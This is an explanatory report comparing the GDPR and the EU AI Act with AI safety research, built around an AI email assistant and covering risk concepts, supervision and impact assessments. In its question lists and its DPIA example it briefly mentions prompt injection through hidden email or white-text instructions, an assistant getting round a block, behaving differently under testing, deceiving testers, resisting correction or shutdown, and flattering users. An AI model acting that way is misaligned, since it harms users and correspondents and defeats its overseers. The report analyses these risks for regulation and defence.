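# Data Protection Law and AI Risk Regulation: How They Overlap, Conflict and Could Work Together

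## Two bodies of law and the people who work with them

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. AI risk regulation is newer and covers the harm that AI systems can cause, whether or not they handle such information. In the European Union, the main texts are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, and the AI Act of 2024, which the EU amended in the summer of 2026. AI safety research works on preventing serious harm from misuse, accidents and, in the most extreme case, people losing control of an AI system. Those who apply the GDPR and those who test AI models use many of the same terms, such as "risk", "assessment", "incident" and "oversight", but do not always mean the same things by them.

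### One assistant, two sets of questions

Both groups have reason to look at an AI assistant connected to a user's email account. It reads incoming messages, drafts replies, finds old attachments and, if the user allows it, sends mail and books travel. Such an assistant is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps using software, accounts or other tools.

A data protection authority (DPA), the independent public body that supervises and enforces data protection law, would want to know:

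- Which company decides why and how the assistant processes the messages, and therefore answers for it?
- What legal ground does that company have for reading mail from people who never signed up?
- Does the assistant need the whole mailbox, or would one folder do?
- What does it store, for how long, and does the company train its models on any of it?
- How could a correspondent find out about the assistant, object to it, or have a message deleted?

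Companies already face these questions. In December 2026 the Irish Data Protection Commission disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that several technology companies had planned to train AI models on what their agents extracted from private messages. The authority told them that this would breach the GDPR, and they promised not to do it. It also drew attention to the people who correspond with an agent's user, who probably don't know that the agent is reading their messages. In *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, Spain's DPA, the AEPD, advises users to ask before delegating what the assistant can see, remember and do in their name, where it sends their data, and whom else it affects. The AEPD adds that users can often let an assistant read without letting it send or delete. Europa Press covered the advice in October in *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones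 permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026), highlighting the warning against standing authorisations.

An AI safety researcher would start elsewhere:

- Can a stranger take over the assistant by sending it an email with instructions hidden in the text? (The usual name for this is prompt injection.)
- What is the underlying model able to do in the wrong hands, such as writing tailored fraud by the thousand?
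- When something blocks the task, does the assistant stay within what the user authorised, or does it look for a way round?
- Does it behave the same way when it has signs that someone is testing it?
- Could anyone notice a mistake and stop it in time, given that every copy of the assistant may make the same one?

The first of these would worry a DPA just as much. If an assistant obeys a hidden instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger, that is both a safety failure and a personal data breach. The other risks depend very little on whose data the mailbox contains. If it held machine-generated stock reports instead of private letters, most of the safety researcher's concerns would remain, but almost all of the DPA's would disappear. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) draws this boundary itself in *Data protection and privacy risks*, which examines AI agents at length but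 places "collective disempowerment" out of scope, along with job losses and effects on the environment and competition.

### Data protection law

The GDPR rests on Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data. The article already contains the main elements of the GDPR. Organisations must process data fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another legal basis. People have the right to see the data that others hold about them and to have errors corrected. An independent authority must check compliance with these rules.

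Personal data means any information relating to a living person who is identified or can be identified. An email address usually counts, and so does a remark about an unnamed colleague if the reader can work out who it is. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the controller, and it bears most of the GDPR's duties. An AI agent cannot be a controller because, according to the ICO, agents are not legal entities, even if organisations may try to blame them for errors.

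Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the principles for processing personal data. A controller must have a lawful ground for the processing, treat people fairly and tell them how their data are used (lawfulness, fairness and transparency). It must collect data for stated purposes and may not use them for incompatible ones (purpose limitation). It may process only the personal data necessary for those purposes (data minimisation). It must keep the data correct and, where necessary, up to date (accuracy). It must delete or anonymise the data once the purpose no longer requires identifying people (storage limitation). It must protect the data against loss and intrusion (integrity and confidentiality). It must be able to show that it has complied with all these principles (accountability).

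The legislators who agreed on these principles in 2016 did not have AI agents in mind. In *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, Minssen sees this as a fundamental challenge, because the law depends on assumptions about consent and purpose that open-ended, self-directed systems strain. The ICO is less alarmed, though it recognises the danger that companies will define purposes so broadly that any use fits. It proposes an old practice from computer security, which is to give the system access only to what the task requires, and never to information that might just be useful later. This looks workable for the email assistant. "Manage my inbox" is a vague purpose, but a company can still separate reading emails from sending them, and running the service from training future models.

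Every act of processing also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. AI companies rely heavily on legitimate interests because they cannot collect consent from everyone whose name appears in a training set drawn from the web, or from everyone who might write to a user.

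A controller can rely on legitimate interest only if three conditions are all met. The controller or a third party must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned must not take precedence. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's DPAs agree on common interpretations, restates these conditions in its consultation draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Running a useful email assistant easily meets the first condition, but it fails the second if the assistant could do the same job with less data. Most of the argument is about the third, the balancing test, in which safeguards such as filtering out certain kinds of data count in the controller's favour. When the Irish authority called training on private communications a serious intrusion,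 it did not say which condition the companies had failed, but its wording fits the balancing test.

Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to special categories of data, including data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. It prohibits processing them unless an exception applies. A mailbox contains a lot of such data, such as letters from a clinic, and few users move it to a separate folder before they connect an assistant.

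People also have rights they can exercise directly against the controller. They can obtain a copy of their data, have them corrected and in certain cases erased, take them to another service, and object to processing that rests on legitimate interest. Article 22 adds a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. If a controller refuses, the person can complain to a DPA, go to court, or both. DPAs investigate, order changes, impose fines and give advice. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025, groups its observations under transparency, legal basis, the right to object, minimisation, children and automated decisions. These headings closely follow the GDPR's own topics. Inside companies, lawyers, engineers and data protection officers do the corresponding work.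 The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer.

### The AI Act

The AI Act comes from a different family of laws. For decades the EU has regulated lifts, toys and medical devices in roughly the same way. Legislation sets essential requirements, European standards bodies write the technical detail, manufacturers show before sale that their products conform, and national market surveillance authorities check products on the market. A manufacturer that follows the official standards is presumed to meet the requirements. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it applied this approach to software. The Act's main duties fall on the provider, who develops an AI system or model and places it on the market. The deployer, who uses a system professionally, has lesser duties.

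Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes the result as two regulatory logics: the AI Act is a product safety law with a concern for individual rights built in, while the GDPR directly enshrines a fundamental right. The difference matters most to the people affected, who have a whole chapter of rights under the GDPR but very few under the AI Act, as with other product safety law.

The Act's requirements are stricter for some uses of AI than for others. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The 2026 amendment added the ninth ban, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people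 without their consent. Several of these bans could equally appear in a data protection statute.

The second level, below the bans, covers high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs outside certification under EU law, or a safety component of one, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery. It can also be high-risk because it serves a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring credit or marking exams. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it, keep logs, make human oversight possible and ensure accuracy and cybersecurity. The third level requires disclosure, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The Act leaves systems at the fourth level largely unregulated.

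An ordinary email assistant belongs near the bottom of this scale, but it can move up if its use changes. For example, a personnel manager might set it up to rank the job applications that arrive in the inbox. Recruitment is a listed high-risk use, and under Article 25 a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider.

General-purpose models, which underlie such assistants, fitted this scheme badly because they have no single use by which to classify them. The Council and the Parliament added a chapter on them during the negotiations because the Commission's proposal had none, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Providers of these models must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

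Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second without pause, would reach that threshold in less than twelve days.

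The Act uses computation as a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure and cannot be measured before the model exists. The proxy is convenient because a company knows its computing budget in advance, but it becomes less accurate as better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations. To allow for this, the Act lets the Commission add a model below the threshold to the tier or change the threshold by delegated act, and lets a provider above the threshold argue that its model does not belong. Providers in the tier must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. Of the Act's duties, these are the closest to what AI safety researchers do. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises compliance.

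### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The 2026 amendment is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and Council signed it on 8 July 2026, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later. It is best known for delaying the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. The requirements for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from the end of 2027. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from the summer of 2028.

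| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, including systemic risk; governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The new ban on sexual material; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
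| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for testing AI systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The new requirements do not apply to older high-risk systems until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

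The legislators justified the postponement by pointing to missing technical standards and to member states that had not set up their authorities. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery in April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, but the standards bodies missed both dates. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026.

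Critics of the Omnibus disagree about whether it changes too little or too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes mostly cosmetic and concludes that they only give Brussels more time. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, examined the proposal in January and feared it would go too far. In its *114th Plenary meeting* (2026) announcement, the EDPB supports simpler administration but insists that it must not lower the protection of fundamental rights. On the delay itself, Raposo's argument is more convincing so far, because extra time helps companies only if the standards arrive, and only one has.

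### When both laws apply

Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as the Omnibus rewrote it, is the rule that joins the two laws. It provides that data protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act, and that the Act does not affect the GDPR. The Act's explanatory text, in the European Commission's *Recital 10*, extends this to the tasks and powers of the supervisory authorities. The rule has two exceptions. Article 4a permits the use of special category data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias in AI systems, and Article 59 permits some reuse of personal data in regulatory sandboxes for projects in the public interest.

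So the obligations apply cumulatively, and compliance with one law is no defence under the other. The two laws normally overlap. In *Leveraging GDPR compliance*, Hullen counts more than 30 references to the GDPR in the AI Act and explains the overlap by noting that many models learn from data sets that include personal data, and that most systems have users who can be identified by a log-in.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not bind the personnel manager's firm until December 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone the GDPR's requirements, which have applied all along. The firm must have a legal basis for processing applicants' data, inform the applicants and observe the limits on automated decisions.

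The roles in the two laws do not match exactly. The firm is a deployer under the AI Act and, for the applicants' data, a controller under the GDPR. The company that made the assistant is a provider under the AI Act. Under the GDPR it may be only a processor, which handles data on the firm's instructions, but it becomes a controller if it decides to train its own models on the firm's mail. A private user at home is neither a deployer nor a controller, because both laws exempt purely personal use, but the company that made the assistant is still bound by both.

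Supervision is also divided. If one corporate group built both the assistant and the model it runs on, the Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive competence over the assistant under the AI Act, with some exceptions, while the DPAs keep theirs under the GDPR. Two authorities may then examine the same log files and want different things done with them. *EU Digital Laws* (2026), a comparison by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), notes that records kept for traceability under the AI Act may contain personal data and so complicate a person's right to have that data erased. The EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* page confirms that the AI Office and the EDPB have been drafting joint guidelines on such points. In June 2026, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) said a final version might be adopted at the end of the year.

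### Who AI safety researchers are

AI safety researchers do not work from a particular statute. Some test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. Others work on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend, or on interpretability, which means trying to work out what happens inside it. Others design safeguards meant to hold even if the model works against them. Those who work on policy write about licensing, incident reporting or international agreements, and they have the most in common with lawyers.

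AI safety researchers work in four kinds of organization. Safety teams at large AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have the most access to the models but are the least independent of the companies that sell them. Independent institutes such as METR and Redwood Research usually see only what a company agrees to show them. Universities train most of the researchers and do much of the work that doesn't require access to the newest models. Since 2023, governments have also set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models. The first was the UK's, now called the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

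Hardly anyone who works on AI safety can order a company to do anything. A DPA can prohibit processing that it finds unlawful, but a safety researcher who finds that a model deceives its testers can only publish, warn a government or argue with an employer, and the company then decides what to do. Even the government institutes are mostly testers without a regulator's powers. The proper counterparts of the DPAs are the AI Office and the national market surveillance authorities. Comparing data protection with AI safety therefore partly means comparing an authority with a research field, and this alone explains some of their differences. A regulator must apply existing law to the case before it, while a researcher can spend three years on a danger that no law mentions.

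### The United Kingdom, Australia and the United States

Outside the EU, the pairing is less complete. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Australia has its Privacy Act of 1988, but neither country has a general statute comparable to the AI Act. Both rely largely on existing regulators and laws to govern AI. The United States has no general federal data protection law. Sector statutes protect some data, such as health records and children's data, and a growing number of states have privacy laws, of which California's is the best known. An American user of the email assistant may therefore have a right to see or delete the data it holds in some states but not in others.

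## What counts as a risk, and whose risk it is

The GDPR and the AI Act both require more of an organisation when the risk is higher, so its obligations depend heavily on what it counts as a risk. A company that assesses an email assistant under both laws may have to consider different harms to different people for each. The assistant's usefulness may also be relevant to only one of the assessments.

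### Four meanings of risk

Together, the two laws contain three notions of risk. AI safety researchers often use a fourth, the small chance of a very large disaster.

| Notion of risk | Who bears the harm | Over what period | Can a benefit offset it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to rights and freedoms (GDPR) | Individuals | No fixed limit; the assessment starts from the planned processing | Not in the assessment of risk, but it can help to justify the processing |
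| Risk (AI Act) | Anyone whose health, safety or rights a system may harm | The system's lifetime | Not in the definition, but in practice when someone judges what risk is acceptable |
| Systemic risk (AI Act) | The public, or society as a whole | As far ahead as effects are reasonably foreseeable | Not in the definition |
| Catastrophic risk (AI safety research) | Whole populations, perhaps future generations | From the next few years to the distant future | Researchers disagree |

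The GDPR refers to "risk to the rights and freedoms of natural persons", meaning people rather than companies, but does not define the phrase. Kloza, D’hulst and Aouadi (2025), in *What could possibly go wrong*, work out its meaning from the articles and recitals. The risk is that processing personal data will have bad consequences for people, such as discrimination, identity theft or a damaged reputation, and the assessor must estimate both likelihood and severity. The consequences need not be physical or financial, and they can affect any fundamental right, including free expression and a fair trial. A fine for the controller does not count because it is a compliance risk, which people frequently confuse with the risk to rights.

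The people at risk need not be those whose data the controller processes. Yeung and Bygrave (2021), in *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*, read the GDPR as requiring a broad assessment of possible interference with anyone's rights. The *Statement on the role of a risk-based approach in data protection legal* (2014), by the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, goes further and includes effects on society such as a loss of trust. It also says that the controller's legitimate interest is not part of the risk assessment and counts only in the balancing test, when the controller needs a legal basis. The convenience of an email assistant may therefore help to justify reading the mail, but it cannot reduce the risk to the correspondents.

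The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm will occur and the severity of that harm (Future of Life Institute, *Article 3*). This definition is familiar from product safety and suits a surgical robot, whose failures the manufacturer can count. Damage to property can also matter, since the European Union's recitals to the Digital Omnibus link the term "safety component" to the health and safety of persons or property. The definition leaves out benefits, but they become relevant when a provider has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. Kaminski (2023) observes in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that risk regulation usually assumes people will use a technology and tries to repair it until they can. The AI Act's banned practices are the exception, because legislators decided in advance that repair was not enough.

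Systemic risk has a longer definition, which Kloza and colleagues quote. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many products that other companies build on a model. One firm's recruitment tool rejecting older applicants is a risk in the ordinary sense, but a fault in the model underneath a thousand such tools could be systemic.

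"Systemic risk" has another meaning in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) explain that very large platforms and search engines must manage systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and threats to privacy. These duties depend on the size of the service, not the capability of a model. The final version of the guidelines, adopted in September 2026, adds that a platform which finds such a risk will probably also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The same processing can therefore endanger both society and an individual's rights.

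AI safety researchers have no statutory definition of risk to work from. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) describes dangers ranging from harm to vulnerable communities to, in the worst case, a threat to human existence. Kaminski explains that in complex systems, a great many tiny events can coexist with a few enormous ones. If human height followed this pattern, most people would be very short, but nobody would be surprised to meet a hundred-foot giant now and then. This gives researchers who focus on the most severe dangers a statistical reason to doubt that years of minor incidents show how bad the worst one could be.

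### Which concerns belong to which field

Surveillance, profiling and loss of control over one's data fall mainly under data protection. These harms can occur even when a system works as its maker intended. The risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid falls mainly under AI safety, as does the risk that operators can no longer correct a system or switch it off.

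Both fields treat manipulation as a risk. A DPA looks first at the profile a company uses to judge which message will work on whom. The EDPB wants platforms that recommend content to give users an equal choice between a version based on profiling and one without it, and not to nudge them towards the former. If a user chooses the version without profiling, the platform should stop collecting data to profile that user. An AI safety researcher would still worry about a chatbot that has no information about its users and persuades them by flattery or skilful argument in millions of conversations at once.

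Discrimination also concerns both fields, and neither has a settled way to measure it. Some lawyers think equal treatment means applying the same rule to everyone, while others think it means correcting for existing disadvantage. Kaminski points out that an engineer who picks a fairness metric takes a side in this dispute, often without noticing.

Protecting children from harmful content can conflict with protecting personal data. The table of references in *The Concept of “Risk” in the GDPR* (Efroni, Mischau and colleagues, 2019) includes Recital 38, which explains that children may be less aware of the risks of data processing. But to shield children from harmful content, a service has to find out which users are children, and so it learns something about every user's age. The EDPB accepts that minors' safety can justify some processing. It advises platforms against age checks that identify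 users unambiguously, and against storing a user's age permanently based only on the DSA's child protection rules.

Insecure systems cause the least disagreement, since the weakness that exposes a mailbox may also let an intruder steal the model itself.

### Can rights be managed as risks?

Risk regulation has attractions for AI. Kaminski grants in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* that harms from AI tend to be systemic, large in scale and hard to trace to a cause, and that many have not happened yet. Courts that compensate one victim at a time handle such harms badly. There is, however, a case against treating fundamental rights in the same way.

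1. A right marks a boundary. Yeung and Bygrave hold that any unjustified interference with a fundamental right is a serious moral wrong, whether or not it causes tangible harm. A stranger who reads someone's diary and tells nobody has still done wrong.
2. A risk is a quantity: the probability of an event multiplied by the measurable loss. Yeung and Bygrave borrow the example of a water purifier that is toxic to fish. If a lake holds 100 fish and the risk is 20%, the expected loss is 20 fish, and it makes no difference which ones.
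3. Gains can cancel losses. Anyone who adds up effects over a whole population may, as Kaminski warns, dismiss an immense harm to one person because the collective benefit is large.
4. Harms that nobody can measure tend to drop out. Kaminski cites the American nuclear regulator, which refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify them. Injuries to dignity or autonomy are no easier.
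5. An organisation that manages rights as risks will therefore tolerate some wrongs because they are rare, hard to measure or useful to other people.

Kaminski also worries about who decides which risks are tolerable. The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to private standards bodies, and the GDPR leaves companies room to decide what "fairness" requires of them. A number can also hide a political choice. When American regulators had to infer cancer risks for humans from animal studies, they settled on a conversion factor of one hundred, based more on intuition than on science. In *A risk to a right*, van Dijk, Rommetveit and Gellert suspect that merging the ideas of risk and rights could change the meaning of both unpredictably. They also ask whether impact assessments, in the form then proposed, might themselves put privacy at risk.

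The argument is convincing about sums over populations, but it makes rights look more rigid than they are in law. European law allows interference with most rights if it is necessary and proportionate, and judging proportionality requires asking how much a right is interfered with. Yeung and Bygrave distinguish between reading one private letter and reading five years of diaries, although they deny that violations can simply be ranked from trivial to serious. The EU's Court of Justice has also held, in cases that Kloza and colleagues cite, that a breach of the GDPR entitles a claimant to compensation only if the claimant has suffered actual damage.

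*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reason about degrees of risk without multiplying anything. An assessor would go through the ways people might use a system, from the general (policing) to the specific (facial recognition, or the evaluation of evidence). For each use, the assessor would identify which legal duties the system might breach and which rights it would advance or set back. Where rights conflict, the assessor would then carry out a proportionality analysis.

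The GDPR also provides a more direct reply, since it already adjusts duties to risk. The Article 29 Working Party explained in 2014 that people keep the same rights at every level of risk and the basic principles stay the same. Only the work a controller must do to comply varies, such as security measures, documentation and impact assessments. A subscriber to a gardening newsletter has the same right to see their data as a hospital patient, but the gardening club doesn't have to carry out the impact assessment that the hospital does.

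Yeung and Bygrave turn this into a procedure. If a plan clearly violates a fundamental right, it is unlawful and there is nothing to assess. Their example is a home assistant that records all the residents' conversations to profile them for advertising. Risk assessment is for doubtful cases, where the safeguards must become stricter as a violation becomes more likely or more severe. On this reading, the assessor estimates the chance of a violation but does not negotiate what counts as one. This answers the objection about gains cancelling losses. It helps less with harms that nobody can measure, because someone, usually the controller, still has to judge how severe a loss of autonomy is.

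Not everyone accepts the reconciliation. Quelle (2017), in *The 'Risk Revolution' in EU Data Protection Law*, sees a direct conflict between a risk-based approach and individual rights that do not scale with risk. *The Role of Risk Management in Data Protection* (2014), by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank attached to a law firm, agrees with the regulators that risk management does not alter rights, but calls risk management "fundamentally a balancing test". If that is right, the company's interests return to the assessment from which the Working Party had excluded them.

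Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, go much further. They argue that rights in the GDPR and the AI Act serve to manage risk, balance interests and keep a union of many states stable. They reject the common view, which they associate above all with the legal scholar Anu Bradford, that rights drive EU technology law. Their account fits the AI Act, which grants few individual rights, better than it fits the GDPR. Under the GDPR, a person can demand a copy of their data from a company even if its processing endangers nobody, and risk management alone would not explain that right.

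### Should catastrophes come first?

Some AI safety researchers are more willing to use expected loss to decide where effort should go. An accident that could kill millions or end human control over AI has a large expected loss even if its probability is small, and nobody could repair the damage afterwards. By contrast, a rejected job applicant can appeal, and the victim of a data leak can at least claim compensation. Companies also have too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Kolt (2024) argues that the leading AI developers are under pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause.

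The precautionary principle has no agreed definition, according to Kaminski, but its central idea is that governments should try to prevent serious harm even while the science is uncertain. The United States applies the principle to medicines and nuclear reactors, although it is usually associated with Europe. Both are prohibited until a regulator finds them safe enough. Requiring a licence for the most capable AI models would follow the same logic.

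Nobody knows the probabilities involved. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) distinguishes risk, which can be managed, from uncertainty about outcomes that nobody can know in advance. Howell argues that regulation based on risk management cannot prevent the unknowable, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures for the chance of an AI catastrophe, but a weaker reason to do without precautions. Medicines regulators insist on trials because they do not know a new drug's side effects in advance.

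Critics also object that talk of future disasters draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as applicants rejected by a biased system. The worry is reasonable, because legislators' time and research budgets are limited. But there is no sign that concern about catastrophes delayed the EU's rules for recruitment and credit scoring, which do not yet apply although the rules on systemic risk do. Legislators gave other reasons for the delay. Arbel and colleagues treat present and future harm in a single account of what AI may do to society.

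Concern for present rights also overlaps with concern about future catastrophe. Yeung and Bygrave recall that the early debate on data protection drew on the memory of totalitarian states, including the Nazi regime's use of official records to identify Jews. Data protection lawyers have had a catastrophe in mind from the start, and one reason to limit small intrusions was to keep anyone from accumulating the power those states had. One concern has to be ranked above the other only where preventing a disaster would itself intrude on people's rights.

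### Ten million small intrusions

Suppose that a company runs an AI service with 10 million users. There is a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that someone will misuse it and cause an accident that kills 100,000 people. The company can prevent this by having software scan every user's conversations, which is a small intrusion but a certain one. Without the scanning, the expected number of deaths is

100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 a year.

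A cost-benefit analyst needs a value V for preventing one death and a cost c for each user's loss of privacy over a year. Scanning is worthwhile if 10 × V is greater than 10,000,000 × c, so c must be less than a millionth of V. If V is €5 million, a figure chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple, the company should scan as long as the average user's loss of privacy is valued at less than €5 a year. At €1 per user, the total privacy loss is €10 million, compared with €50 million for the deaths prevented. At €20, the privacy loss rises to €200 million, and the analyst would advise against scanning.

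A lawyer who applies a rights-based rule starts instead by asking whether the scanning is necessary and whether a less intrusive measure would be enough. Suppose 100,000 of the users have access to laboratory tools, and scanning only their conversations would remove nine-tenths of the danger. Extending the scanning to the other 9.9 million users would prevent one more expected death a year, a benefit valued at €5 million. If each of those users puts the harm of being scanned at only 10 cents, the total cost is €990,000, and the analyst recommends scanning everyone. The lawyer would probably stop at the 100,000, because the other users have given no grounds for suspicion, however little they mind being scanned.

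A rights-based rule does not always favour privacy. When the analyst refuses to scan at €20 a head, the lawyer may object that the potential victims have a right to life. Someone who compares claims one person at a time may conclude that no number of minor annoyances outweighs a death. The analyst could answer that, before the accident, each person faces only a slight chance of death. If all the victims would be users, each user's chance is one in a million a year, and many might prefer that risk to having their conversations scanned. If the victims would be other people, the users' preferences cannot settle the question, because the people in danger are not the ones being scanned.

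The analyst's result also depends on a probability that nobody can check. If the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, the chance of thirty years without an accident is 99.7%. If it is 1 in 1,000, the chance is still 97%. Thirty years of experience would hardly help anyone distinguish the two risks, yet the acceptable cost per user is €5 for the first and €50 for the second. The lawyer also needs an estimate of the danger to judge whether scanning is proportionate, but it doesn't have to be precise enough to use in a calculation.

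### What each field could take over

DPAs already use scenarios to assess risk. In the French authority's method, which Kloza and colleagues quote, the assessor imagines a feared event and the threats that could cause it, then estimates severity and likelihood. AI safety researchers could help extend both scales. The severity scale should cover events that affect millions of people on the same day or that nobody can reverse, such as a hidden flaw that exposes every mailbox connected to a popular assistant. The likelihood scale should be designed so that assessors can't dismiss such an event just because it is improbable.

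The database that Kloza and colleagues propose would be a practical place for these scenarios. It would list possible bad consequences of data processing and tag each one, for instance by the kind of person affected, so that assessors could filter the list for their own case. Kloza and colleagues also argue, fairly, that a controller need only make a reasonable effort to identify risks, so a DPA should not blame the controller merely because its assessment missed something that later happened.

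AI safety researchers could learn from DPAs to ask who bears the harm. Risk analysts have often based their calculations on an average person, who, Kaminski notes, is typically an adult white man. Their results may therefore miss greater harm to people who differ from that average. In the scanning example, suppose the software wrongly flags one user in 100,000 each year. Each year, 100 people may then lose their accounts or have to explain themselves to the police. If each suffers a loss of €50,000, the total is €5 million, or 50 cents per user, which would hardly change the calculation. A safety researcher who listed these 100 people separately would have to say how they can find out what happened, whom they can complain to and who will compensate them.

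## How risks are assessed: legal impact assessments and tests of the model

The GDPR and the AI Act both leave the first assessment of a risk to the organisation that creates it. Under the GDPR, a controller writes a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). From the end of 2027, the AI Act will require some deployers to add a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Developers of the most capable models must also test what those models can do. The people who write impact assessments work mainly from documents, while the developers' engineers run the model itself, so one group may never learn of a danger that is obvious to the other.

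### The data protection impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a DPIA before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. It gives three examples: automated evaluation that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of special category data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National DPAs publish lists of further cases. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2024) reports an earlier count of 94 separate conditions that require a DPIA across the GDPR, EDPB guidelines and the lists of 30 countries. A company may therefore need a DPIA for processing in one country but not for the same processing in another. By the same count, though, 22 of the 25 high-risk uses listed in the AI Act require a DPIA, and the other three may.

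Suppose the personnel manager from the earlier example wants the email assistant to rank job applications. The firm would go through five steps.

1. It describes the processing: what the assistant does with the applications, for what purpose, who receives the results and how long the firm keeps them. Pandit and Rintamäki derive 18 items for this description from the GDPR. For AI agents, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, want the provider to begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.
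2. It asks whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. A manager with 40 applications can read them all, so the case for an AI ranking is weak. With 4,000 it is stronger, but the assistant still doesn't need access to the rest of the mailbox.
3. It identifies the risks, and for each one the source, the threat, the likelihood and the severity. The assistant might mark down applicants with gaps in their careers, which would disadvantage many mothers. An applicant might hide an instruction in white text telling the assistant to put that application first.
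4. It chooses measures against these risks. It could remove photographs and dates of birth, have a person read a sample of the low-ranked applications, and block the assistant from sending mail.
5. It judges the risk that remains. If this is still high, Article 36 obliges the firm to consult the DPA before it starts.

In a prior consultation, the DPA has eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the processing would break the GDPR, and it can take another six in complex cases. It can also use its other powers, including banning the processing. The GDPR does not make the processing depend on the DPA's approval, so Pandit and Rintamäki overstate the procedure when they describe it as a way to obtain authorisation.

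The firm must ask its data protection officer, if it has one, for advice, and should seek the applicants' views where appropriate. It must review the assessment when the risk changes, but does not have to publish it. The people who rate the remaining risk often work for the department that wants the product. If they rate it as moderate, the firm does not have to show the assessment to anyone unless the DPA asks.

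### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Fewer organisations will have to carry out a FRIA. According to CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), the duty covers public bodies, private companies that deliver public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to assess insurance risks. A town council that uses an AI assistant to rank job applicants will therefore need one, but an ordinary private firm using the same assistant will not, even though recruitment is a high-risk use.

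Under Article 27 of the AI Act, the council must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people the system may affect. It must also set out the specific risks of harm to those groups, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. Before first using the system, it must send the results to the market surveillance authority on a template that the AI Office has to provide. CECU calls this a self-assessment with few procedural requirements. The council must notify the authority, but Article 27 has no equivalent of the GDPR's prior consultation.

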